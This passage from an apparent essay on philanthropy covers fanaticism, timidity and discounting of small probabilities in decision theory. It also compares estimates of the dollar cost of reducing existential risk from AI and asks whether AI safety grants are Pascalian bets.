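To show why timidity is hard to accept, they describe a raffle with a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 people. Suppose someone redesigns the machine to save 10,000 people, but with a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. The new machine is clearly better. The next version has the same chance of a fault and saves 100,000 people, or 998 if the fault occurs, so it is better again. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people if it works and nobody if it has a fault. If each version is better than the one before, a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people is better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. A timid person must reject some step of this kind, even though, if the machine is activated, the step makes a huge gain almost certain at the risk of one extra death.

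A timid donor's choices can also depend on places she cannot affect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a distant galaxy contains a million happy people. She can choose to create a million trillion happy lives here if those people exist, or a million if they don't and a one-in-10-trillion event also occurs. The first option is obviously better. But across the whole universe, the second option slightly raises the chance that at least a million happy people exist, while the first greatly raises the number who might exist. For some numbers like these, a timid donor must deny that the first option is better.

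Recklessness has its own strange results. The St Petersburg gamble saves two people if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A risk-neutral donor therefore prefers the gamble to any result it could have. If she has one such gamble and learns the result of another, she will want to keep hers whatever that result is, although the two gambles were equally good beforehand. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory faces a problem like this unless it gives up the even more basic principle that an option at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.

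A reckless donor also has to prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes someone with $2,000 who can either save a life with bednets or fund research into an exotic form of computing. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Wilkinson thinks funding the research is better.

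### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

People who accept fanaticism usually do so because expected value theory requires it. Wilkinson instead argues for it from premises that many critics of expected value theory would accept.

| Argument | Main premises |
|---|---|
| Chain of trades | Betterness is transitive, and a large enough increase in a prize can always make up for some slight fall in its probability. |
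| Scale | Betterness is transitive and respects stochastic dominance. Multiplying all the stakes by the same number doesn't change a ranking, and tiny differences in probability don't matter enormously. |
| Ancient Egypt | Betterness respects stochastic dominance. Neither events in ancient Egypt nor uncertainty about them can change the ranking of options that don't affect them. |
| Indus Valley | Betterness respects stochastic dominance. Known events in the past don't change a ranking, and a judgement that would be correct whatever we learned is correct now. |

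The scale argument begins with someone who would never give up saving 200 lives for certain in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of a prize, however large. Suppose she would give up saving one life for a big enough prize at those odds. She then changes her mind when the life and the prize are both multiplied by 200, although the two choices have the same structure. Suppose instead that she would not give up any certain benefit, however small. Then there must be two probabilities between one in a million and certainty, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than even the smallest benefit at the higher one.

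The Indus Valley argument applies Tarsney's result about background uncertainty. A donor who rejects fanaticism thinks some long shot is no better than a safe grant, even though the long shot has a higher expected value. Suppose she is very uncertain how much happiness there was in the Bronze Age cities of the Indus Valley. If her uncertainty is of the right kind, stochastic dominance requires her to prefer the long shot. Yet she knows that, whatever she discovered from years of studying those cities, she would conclude that the long shot was no better.

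Wilkinson also questions the intuition against fanaticism because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. This is a good reason to distrust quick reactions to very long odds, but a weaker reason to accept fanaticism, because many people still find it implausible after they understand the odds.

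### Russell's objection

In *On two arguments for fanaticism*, Russell (2023) finds neither the argument from distant places nor the Indus Valley argument persuasive. The argument from distant places relies on separability, the principle that adding the same background to two options never changes which is better. If only the number of happy lives matters, separability contradicts stochastic dominance.

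In a simplified version of the problem, one gamble creates happy lives according to the St Petersburg rule if a separate coin lands heads, and none if it lands tails. A second gamble does the same with heads and tails reversed. The two are equally good. Now suppose that a distant galaxy is running the heads gamble, with the same coin tosses. The table shows the total number of happy lives.

| Probability | Heads gamble here too | Tails gamble here |
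|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1/16 | 16 | 16 |

The pattern continues forever. The tails gamble is now better by stochastic dominance, so adding the same background to each option has changed their ranking.

We could avoid the contradiction by applying separability only to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. The restricted principle still supports fanaticism, but Russell sees no obvious reason to accept it without also accepting the full principle. He finds the same pattern in the Indus Valley argument, where the general principle about what we would conclude if we learned more counts against fanaticism, and only restricted versions support fanaticism. Russell does not know whether fanaticism is true, but thinks every consistent view is very strange.

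Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, replies with a different restriction, applying separability only when the background is statistically independent of both options, as events in ancient Egypt usually are. In the example above, the same coin flip determines what happens in both galaxies, so the principle doesn't apply and the contradiction disappears. The restricted principle still implies fanaticism when combined with stochastic dominance.

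The same two premises imply almost everything in expected value theory, including the rejection of risk aversion about how the world turns out. A donor who follows Buchak's rule therefore has a reason to doubt the premises, since she already thinks that uncertainty about the rest of the world can affect how cautious she should be. Wilkinson cannot defend his principle with the usual sure-thing principle, which is that an option is better if it would be better whatever the answer to some question. That principle implies that each of two separate St Petersburg gambles is better than the other, so he looks for a weaker version.

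Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, responds to the trilemma by treating formal decision theory as a tool that fails when values are huge and that people can rationally do without. This may be a sensible attitude to the devil's last ticket. But a donor still has to choose between the extinction grant and the health programme, and 8 billion lives is not obviously a large enough value to make the theory fail.

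### Putting a limit on value

One way to avoid fanaticism is to maximise expected utility with a utility function that never rises above some limit. For example, a donor could give n lives a utility of

u(n) = n/(n + K)

where K is one trillion. The function gets closer to 1 as n grows but never reaches it. Two hundred certain lives have a utility of about two in 10 billion, so no prize could persuade her to give them up for a chance below one in 5 billion.

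She would still choose the extinction grant. If she counts only the 8 billion people now alive, she would value it at about 40 times as much as the health programme, as a risk-neutral donor would. If she also counts 10¹⁶ future people, she would value it at 5,000 times as much as the programme, while a risk-neutral donor would value it at 50 million times as much. Counting still more future people would make almost no difference to her valuation.

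The difficulty is deciding what the limit applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole world, her choices can depend on whether people live in distant galaxies. Suppose she can either save 10 million people for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of creating 10¹⁶ happy lives. If nobody else exists, she saves the 10 million. If 10¹⁵ happy people already exist elsewhere, she takes the long shot, because 10 million more lives would add very little to that total. If the limit applies instead to the difference she makes, distant people don't affect her choice, but she may choose an option that is stochastically worse for the world, as in the earlier coin case.

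A limit on value can also make someone extremely cautious when the odds are good. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, 10¹⁰ years of happy life almost reach the limit. One option gives a person that many years if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Another gives her 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. She may choose the first option to avoid the extra second of misery.

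A limit also does not rule out every strange long shot. In another of their examples, the people of Utopia believe that their history was wonderful, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was wonderful, the world is already so close to the limit that helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. They might therefore prefer a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

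### Ignoring small probabilities

Probability discounting is the rule that we should treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a letter in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it more recently.

Its supporters disagree widely about the threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Condorcet, a mathematician of the same period, proposed one in 144,768. Monton's figure is about one in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's. A one-in-a-million chance falls below the first two thresholds but far above Monton's.

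Smith argues for discounting on the grounds that nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision. We may all ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, so a reasonable rule should also let us ignore outcomes whose probability is almost zero. Wilkinson objects that the same reasoning would then let us ignore probabilities slightly above the new threshold, and so on until we may ignore everything. Smith seems to prefer a flexible threshold, set below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever there are finitely many outcomes. This deals with the St Petersburg gamble but doesn't rule out fanaticism.

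Monton argues that we only live once, so a person who keeps taking extreme long shots will probably die before any of them succeeds. Wilkinson thinks this argument is less convincing in ethics, because many people make moral choices and some of their long shots will succeed. Grants to reduce extinction risk on a single planet don't average out this way, but Wilkinson thinks the universe may contain infinitely many people making such choices.

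Kosonen argued in 2024 that people who discount small probabilities can end up paying for nothing. Suppose a donor uses Buffon's threshold and has arranged to fund a long shot if a coin lands heads. The long shot has a one-in-8,000 chance of saving 8 million people. Before the toss, her overall chance of success is one in 16,000, which she ignores, so she pays a small fee to switch to a project that would save 100 people for certain if the coin lands heads. If it does, the long shot's chance rises to one in 8,000, which she counts, so she pays another fee to switch back. She could foresee this and refuse the first switch, but she would then be keeping a plan she currently considers worthless.

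### Dividing events into smaller parts

A deeper problem is that a probability depends on how finely we describe an event. Take a grant with a 10% chance of saving 5,000 people. It might succeed in 100,000 equally likely ways, which differ in who survives and when help arrives. Each has a probability of one in a million, so a donor with Buffon's threshold could ignore them all and value the grant at zero. The same is true of almost any event, since we can add details until every possibility is below the threshold.

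Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version called tail discounting. It ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at each end, except to break ties. A very good outcome counts as extreme if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold. Dividing a success into 100,000 equally good versions makes no difference, because their probabilities still add up to 10%.

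Tail discounting still gives odd results near the threshold. It ranks a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives no higher than a chance of creating one, if the first chance is slightly below the threshold and the second slightly above it. And if the threshold is one in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize is still better than any given sure good. A donor who objects to long shots will probably object to that one too.

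### The chance of catastrophe and the chance of being decisive

Tail discounting does not support the many people who turn down the extinction grant on the grounds that its chance of success is too small to count. If humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct, neither survival nor extinction is an unlikely outcome. The grant raises the chance of survival from 90% to 90.0001%. With Buffon's threshold, a donor who uses tail discounting would value this change at slightly more than 8,000 lives and would fund the grant.

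She gets the answer she wants only if she ignores the chance that her own grant is decisive, as Shivani did in Kosonen's example. That means discounting the differences her grant might make rather than the possible outcomes. Discounting outcomes would be enough if the probability of the danger itself were below the threshold, as it might be for some natural disasters.

The online essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies discounting to small changes in probability, which is closer to what this donor needs. But small changes can add up to a large one. Each of the devil's trades lowers the chance of success by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who ignored every change of that size would accept all 50,000 trades, unless she also compared each new ticket with the one she started with. Donors who each ignore their own small effect can make a similar mistake as a group.

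### Letting stochastic dominance decide

Tarsney's own view doesn't require donors to accept fanaticism or to reject it. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that people cannot consistently refuse every fanatical trade if their preferences aren't circular, they respect a minimal form of dominance, and any outcome could be better or worse.

Suppose a donor holds 20,000 equally likely lottery tickets, one of which will win. The smallest prize saves a million lives, and each prize is vastly larger than the one before. She reduces the largest prize to one life saved, in exchange for one more life saved on every other ticket. An opponent of fanaticism who thinks a one in 20,000 chance is negligible should welcome this trade. She then does the same with the next largest prize, and so on until she has traded every prize. No ticket now saves more than 20,000 people, so she is certain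 to do worse than if she had refused all the trades.

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney proposes that rationality requires only that we respect stochastic dominance. If neither option dominates, a donor may choose either. Uncertainty about the rest of the world makes dominance much more common, so this rule is less permissive than it sounds.

Consider any level of value that the world might reach. Saving 200 lives for certain helps the world reach that level only if it would otherwise have fallen short by 200 lives or fewer. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people can help if the world would have fallen short by up to 8 billion. More generally, a chance p of saving V lives stochastically dominates saving v lives for certain if, for every level,

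P(short by at most v) ≤ p × P(short by at most V)

and the left side is smaller for at least one level. Here P is the probability given everything the donor cannot affect.

Suppose this background uncertainty has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that shrink by a constant proportion over equal distances. If V is very large compared with the spread, the long shot dominates when p is at least about v/s, where s is the distribution's scale, a measure of its spread. If the safe option saves 200 lives and the long shot has a one-in-a-million chance of success, s must be at least about 200 million lives, a standard deviation of about 280 million. If s were 200 billion lives, the long shot would dominate even with a one-in-a-billion chance, provided the prize was many times larger than 200 billion lives.

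The background must be independent of the grant, so a donor can use uncertainty about how much value exists on other inhabited planets, but not about whether humanity will survive. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that this is enough to make many long shots dominant when their chance of success is at least one in a billion, and probably when it is much lower. If so, a donor who would otherwise be free to choose the 200 lives must fund the extinction grant, unless its chance of success is small enough that she is free to refuse.

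This gives a threshold that depends on the stakes and the donor's evidence, rather than a fixed number like Buffon's. But it also depends on the shape of her uncertainty in extremely unlikely cases, and few donors could say which shape describes their beliefs about distant civilisations. If the background follows a normal distribution, whose tails shrink much faster, the long shot never dominates, however wide the distribution is.

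The view is also too permissive when there is no background uncertainty. A donor would then be allowed to save one person for certain rather than take a 99.9999% chance of saving a billion, because neither option dominates the other. A donor who had to choose the extinction grant because she was uncertain about what exists on other planets might also be free to save the 200 people once she found out, even if what she learned had no bearing on human extinction.

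## Estimates of how much existential risk a dollar removes

The running example assumes that $1 million lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, or $100 million per basis point. Estimates for real work on AI safety range from under $2 million to more than $1 trillion per basis point. They differ so much partly because nobody can observe the reduction in risk, and partly because they estimate different things. Some are guesses at how much risk a dollar removes, and others at how much a donor or a country should be willing to pay for a reduction in risk.

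### Why no trial can measure the effect

Researchers can compare child deaths in villages with and without bednets, but they cannot run a similar trial for extinction because there is only one world to observe. Even if they could run one across many planets, each with a starting risk of 10%, they would need about 140 million planets in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of one basis point at the usual 5% significance level.

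Economists sometimes use Shapley values to divide credit for a result among everyone who contributed. This is even less practical here, since it requires knowing what would have happened with every possible combination of contributors.

Some intermediate results of a grant are easier to study than its effect on extinction risk. A funder could compare the later careers of applicants who were barely accepted to a fellowship for new researchers with those of applicants who were barely rejected, combining several years of applicants to get a large enough sample. It could also check whether lobbying gets laws passed, though there are rarely enough similar campaigns for a reliable comparison. Even if such studies showed that a grant produced researchers or laws, the funder would still have to guess how much each researcher or law lowers the risk of extinction.

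### Dividing the money by the risk

One simple method divides all the money available for reducing existential risk by the total risk. A study commissioned in the early 2020s by SoGive, which analyses charities, used this method. Its author reasoned that funders should be delighted to spend everything they had if this brought existential risk down to zero. If funders had $10 billion and the risk were 20%, or 2,000 basis points, they could afford to pay $5 million per basis point. The study's own inputs give about $5.4 million, with a range of $1.5 million to $13 million. The author suggests enthusiastically funding anything that removes a basis point of risk for less.

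The $5.4 million figure is a budget. It doesn't show that anyone can reduce existential risk by a basis point for that amount. If the funders in the example had twice as much money, or put the risk at only 10%, the figure would double even if the available projects stayed the same.

The study also sets a ceiling on the acceptable cost of reducing risk, based on the largest project humanity could plausibly organise. In this project, 10 million to 100 million people would work for 5 to 50 years, earning $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and lower the risk from 100% to zero. Near the middle of those ranges, 32 million people earning $63,000 a year for 16 years would cost about $32 trillion, or roughly $3 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points of risk removed. The author would reject any project that costs more per basis point, because at that price even the largest plausible effort could not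 eliminate the whole risk.

That is a weaker reason to reject a small project, and the author concedes that a limit on what humanity could pay does not strictly apply to a much smaller donor. At $4 billion per basis point, the extinction grant and the health programme save equally many present lives on average. A modest safety measure might remove a little risk at that price, even though nobody could scale it up to remove the rest.

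### Dividing a field's effect by its cost

One way to guess the cost of reducing existential risk is to divide what a whole field has spent by how much it has lowered the risk. If a field had spent $1 billion and lowered existential risk by 0.4 percentage points, for example, each basis point would have cost $25 million. The SoGive study applies this method to technical AI safety research. Its author preferred it to estimating the effect of one researcher, because the effect of a whole community is large enough to imagine.

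The resulting price is between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million. With a range this wide, the method of averaging can make a large difference. A risk-neutral donor should divide her spending by the amount of risk she expects it to remove, rather than average the possible prices, because she knows what she will spend but is uncertain about what it will achieve. Suppose $1 million is equally likely to remove one basis point or a thousandth of one. The price is then either $1 million or $1 billion per basis point, which averages about $500 million. But the grant removes about half a basis point on average, so she pays about $2 million per expected basis point.

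In the SoGive model, the mean cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point is about $94 billion, because the field achieves almost nothing in some simulations. The mean reduction per $1 million is 0.136 basis points, which implies a cost of about $7 million per basis point. A $1 million grant would then lower the risk by about 14 in a million in expectation, or about 4 in a million if we use the median instead of the mean.

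The calculation still depends on a guess about what the field has achieved. It also averages over past work, and the next project may be better or worse than that average. The author thinks a few exceptional people may account for most of the field's impact. That would favour selective training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors.

### Working back from a funder's decisions

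Another method is to infer a price from what experienced funders accept or reject. In November 2021, members of an effective altruist forum discussed what a large funder should pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point. The person who raised the question was comfortable with $100 million and leaned towards paying $300 million for urgent opportunities. At $1 billion, they leaned against funding a project directly but would have paid for research and early development. They based these figures on a project that funders had once thought too expensive but had since come to favour, then adjusted for optimism and for money the movement expected to receive.

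Another contributor suggested about $1 billion, reasoning that funders had plenty of money and that the cheaper projects could not grow much without becoming less effective. A third estimated $34 million to $340 million, deliberately using a method they called wrong. They assumed that a fund for reducing long-term risks did 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as global health charities that save a life for about $4,250, and they counted the 800,000 present lives in a basis point of risk. This method assumes the relative effectiveness that a donor comparing the two causes would want to find out.

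In September 2022, the first contributor added a warning that the estimates were not robust and that the true price was more likely higher than lower. The warning also said that too many people might rely on the estimates. Less than two months later, FTX, which was expected to supply much of the movement's new money, collapsed. The 2021 answers are now mainly useful as a record of what funders thought when they expected money to be plentiful.

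Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave a much higher estimate in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that the organisation could save the world for $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point of risk. The estimate came from research into faster responses to new pathogens, which Open Philanthropy had studied as a use for its last dollar because such work could absorb a great deal of money. Cotra meant the estimate to be conservative, and said that work on AI risk looked more cost-effective at the time. Her figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on what a funder needs to pay than to an estimate of what AI safety costs.

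Forum members found her figure confusing because it was so far above what they thought funders would pay. Part of the confusion comes from mixing up willingness to pay, the most a buyer should give for something, with the price. The SoGive study gives the example of headphones bought for under $500 that were worth at least $6,000 to their owner. Similarly, a donor who values a basis point of risk reduction at $1 billion should still try to buy it for $30 million, because the money saved can reduce the risk further. Her willingness to pay should equal the price only for the last project she funds, after she has funded everything cheaper.

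### Multiplying a chain of probabilities

The most direct method estimates the probability of each step between a grant and a catastrophe averted, then multiplies them, as in the earlier example with five conditions. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) uses only two steps. It puts the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% or more over the coming century, and estimates that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avoid at least 1% of such catastrophes. Multiplying these lower bounds gives a reduction of 0.001 percentage points, or a tenth of a basis point, so one basis point costs $10 billion. Kosonen's donor Shivani, whose $10,000 lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 10 billion, paid the same price.

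The 0.1% is deliberately low. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of AI researchers and a survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophes, both with a median of 5%. If we use 5% and change nothing else, the price falls to $200 million. The claim that $1 billion would avoid 1% of catastrophes is harder to check, and they acknowledge that AI safety has no hard quantitative evidence to guide such estimates.

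Better evidence exists for asteroids. By their figures, detecting the remaining asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide would cost at most $1.2 billion, and there is about a one-in-150-million chance that one will hit the Earth in the next century. They assume that a collision would have a 1% chance of causing extinction and that advance warning would cut this by a twentieth. The programme would then lower the risk of extinction by one in 300 billion, at a notional price of $36 quadrillion per basis point. (The price is notional because asteroids pose far less than one basis point of risk in total.)

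For pandemics, they take a risk of one in 22,000 and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce it by 1%. This comes to about $55 trillion per basis point, 5,500 times as much as for AI. The gap arises because the assumed AI risk is about 22 times as large and because they assume that cutting the pandemic risk by 1% takes 250 times as much money. The $250 billion is the top of the expected cost range for a broad health programme, so a project aimed specifically at preventing extinction might be much cheaper. AI safety looks so inexpensive here mainly because of a judgement that $1 billion would cut the AI risk by 1%.

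A longer chain of probabilities can look more careful but be less accurate. If five probabilities are each three times too high, their product is 243 times too high. A chain can also underestimate a grant's value if it includes only one of several routes to success.

### Jones's model of national spending

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) considers spending by a whole country. It begins with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, even if they place no value on future generations. That is more than a year of GDP per person.

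To decide how much to spend, Jones also needs to know what the money would achieve. In his model, spending g years' worth of GDP leaves a risk of

remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^g

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that one year's GDP would remove. In the main case, δ₀ is 1% and both φ and ξ are one half. Spending one year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%.

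Gilson's (2026) account of Jones's work, written for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at over $310 billion. At that rate, the first 25 basis points would cost about $1.2 trillion each. Jones did not base this on measurements. He chose a middle value for the effectiveness of spending and then tested others.

In the model, the optimal policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the optimal share falls to 5.9%, and if one year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk, it falls to zero. Giving future generations together the same weight as today's population raises the optimal share to 29.5%.

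Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

These recommendations are hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million per life. GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. The spending would lower their chance of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at that value. The model appears to compare the benefits of ten years' spending with only one year of lost consumption. If we count all ten years, the best level of spending in the main case is zero.

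Spending would still be worthwhile if reducing risk cost less than Jones assumes. At $10 million per life, removing one basis point of risk is worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion to the whole country. That is 17 times Cotra's conservative price and over 12,000 times the SoGive median. If the true cost is anywhere near the philanthropic estimates, the case for much more public spending is strong, at least until the cheaper opportunities run out.

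Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even with the low probabilities they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But they assume that the payment removes the risk completely, and don't estimate how much risk spending would actually remove. Their conclusion that the world underinvests enormously in AI safety also requires some reason to think that more money would make AI safer.

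### The estimates compared

The table converts the main estimates to dollars per basis point.

| Author and date | Dollars per basis point | Method | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study for SoGive, early 2020s | $5.4 million | Total funds divided by total risk | A price low enough to accept eagerly |
| Study for SoGive, early 2020s | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion; median $27 million | AI safety field's assumed effect divided by its cost | What money buys, ignoring harm |
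| Study for SoGive, early 2020s | About $3 billion | Cost of the largest imaginable project | The most anyone should pay |
| Forum contributors, 2021 | $100 million to $1 billion | Past funding decisions and intuition | What a large funder should pay |
| Cotra, 2021 | $20 billion | Conservative estimate from pathogen research | What a funder's last dollar could at least buy |
| Greaves and MacAskill, 2021 | $10 billion | Two-step chain for AI | What $1 billion could at least buy |
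| Jones, 2025 | About $1.2 trillion | Assumed effectiveness of a year's American GDP | What very large public spending might buy |

The cost estimates by Cotra and by Greaves and MacAskill are both above SoGive's ceiling. The conflict is smaller than it looks because all three were trying to show that money could achieve at least a certain amount, and expected the best projects to achieve more. Jones's estimate is higher still, partly because it applies to trillions of dollars of spending, and the cheapest opportunities would be gone long before that much was spent.

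The running example's $100 million is nearly four times the SoGive median and a hundredth of the price from Greaves and MacAskill, so it is reasonable for an example, but there is little evidence that it is right. Several of the 2021 answers were close to it, but the contributors could read one another's answers and shared many assumptions about the movement's finances, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

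### How new money changes the price

Most of these estimates predate a rapid increase in funding. The entries in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the online grantmaking platform Manifund, add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough, because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice, and the 2026 total includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving that covers all catastrophic risks. The 2026 total also includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By November 2026, the foundation had not published a list of its grants for making society more resilient to AI.

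In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger says that new giving to all causes could reach roughly $40 billion a year if OpenAI and Anthropic go public and their donors spend 10% of their philanthropic assets annually. TNW, a technology news site, traces the figure to Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated those assets at about $370 billion. TNW also points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how highly investors value those companies.

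When funders have more money, they can afford a higher price for each basis point of risk removed. Under SoGive's first method, tripling the money available for the same risk triples the price they can afford. The price they face also tends to rise, because they fund the best projects first. How fast it rises depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each doubling of spending removed the same amount of risk, the increase from $570 million to $1.85 billion would make the next basis point more than three times as expensive. If returns diminished as slowly as Tomasik guessed for charities in general, its price would rise by only 13% to 23%.

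Recent funding rounds give some idea of how many projects are waiting for money. A new programme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications in 2026, and reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but its $1 million paid for only 33. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main round that year. It recommended $63 million after Moskovitz joined its original funder, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The published totals don't show whether the fund found more good projects than it expected or accepted weaker ones.

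A sudden increase could be harder to use well. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, models a scenario in which funding for AI safety grows about 31-fold, from $220 million in 2025 to $6.84 billion in 2028. In that scenario, researchers and organisations could use only $920 million well in 2028 and could not absorb the full amount until 2033. The scenario is very uncertain. Its 2025 figure is less than half of Manifund's total, and nearly all the growth comes from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders selling shares at about the same time.

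If something like this happened, removing the next basis point of risk could become very expensive for a few years and then cheaper as the field grew. Grants that train researchers or start new organisations before the money arrives would be especially valuable, because they would give later donors more to fund. An estimate based on the field's past effect could easily leave out this value, since it counts only what those grants have achieved so far.

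### Grants that raise the risk

SoGive's estimate for AI safety leaves out any harm the field has done. The study acknowledges that the field's overall effect might even be negative, because people connected with the movement helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and these companies' success attracted less cautious competitors. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. Even if they are right, a donor still needs to know how much more likely success is than backfiring.

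One of Duffy's $100 million projects for Rethink Priorities, for example, had an 11% chance of lowering the risk by 10 basis points and a 9% chance of backfiring. If it could fail but not backfire, each basis point would cost about $91 million. The cost would rise to about $154 million if a backfire did half as much harm as a success did good, and to $500 million if the harm equaled the good.

The price per basis point of risk removed grows without limit as a project's expected harm approaches its expected benefit. Once the harm is larger, this price no longer makes sense, since the funder would be paying to increase the risk. Comparing projects by expected risk reduction per dollar avoids this problem, because harm counts as a negative reduction.

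Disagreement about harm is common enough to affect how funders work. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's organisers asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose net benefit was disputed. By comparison, the fund recommended 115 grants in its main round. An estimate that ignores such disputes will make a project look more cost-effective than it is, so a donor who picks the project with the lowest estimated cost is likely to rely on an estimate that is too optimistic.

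## Whether AI safety grants are Pascalian bets

Critics of AI safety funding often compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it sensible to believe in God. A bet is Pascalian if its appeal comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous payoff. Defenders often reply that the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. That may be true, but critics can accept that the risk is high and still doubt that a donor's money would change it.

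### Three different probabilities

An AI safety grant can have a tiny chance of being decisive even when neither the chance that AI causes a catastrophe nor the chance that safety work as a whole prevents one is tiny. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe without further safety work, and that a $2 billion programme would prevent one in 50 such catastrophes. The programme then has a 0.2% chance of preventing a catastrophe. If every dollar contributes equally, a $1 million grant pays for one two-thousandth of the programme and has a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive.

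Whether a grant is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe, not just on how high that risk is. A patient with a 10% chance of dying in an operation shouldn't pay a stranger $1,000 for a lucky charm without asking how much it would change his chances.

AI researchers' estimates of the risk have risen. The research group AI Impacts surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and a journal in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Only about 10% of those invited responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

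Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton as calling 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", but also as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points. Yann LeCun's estimate is below 0.01%.

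These estimates are opinions about something with no precedent, and they depend heavily on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer from an audience at Harvard, before the event began, was between 40% and 60%. People who attend such events are probably more worried than most. On the other side, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about basic ideas in AI safety. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and critics quoted there think the predictions contain too little detail to test. Someone who shares her doubts may reject all these figures. But few of the people who give one think the risk is small enough to ignore,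 and even 0.01% is one in 10,000, which is Buffon's threshold for probabilities worth considering.

Estimates of what safety work can achieve are scarcer. The work can make a difference only if the problem is too hard for AI developers to solve anyway, but not so hard that extra effort is hopeless. If reducing the risk of catastrophe by one basis point costs $100 million, the roughly $1.85 billion of 2026 spending forecast in Manifund's bulletin would have about a one-in-540 chance of preventing a catastrophe. At Cotra's conservative figure of $20 billion per basis point, the chance would be about one in 108,000. Greaves and MacAskill point out that people wear seat belts and cycle helmets to reduce risks of around one in a million, the chance of dying on a 500-mile drive or a 35-mile bicycle ride. Both chances are higher than that, so by that standard the field's work is not Pascalian.

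### The odds a donor can buy

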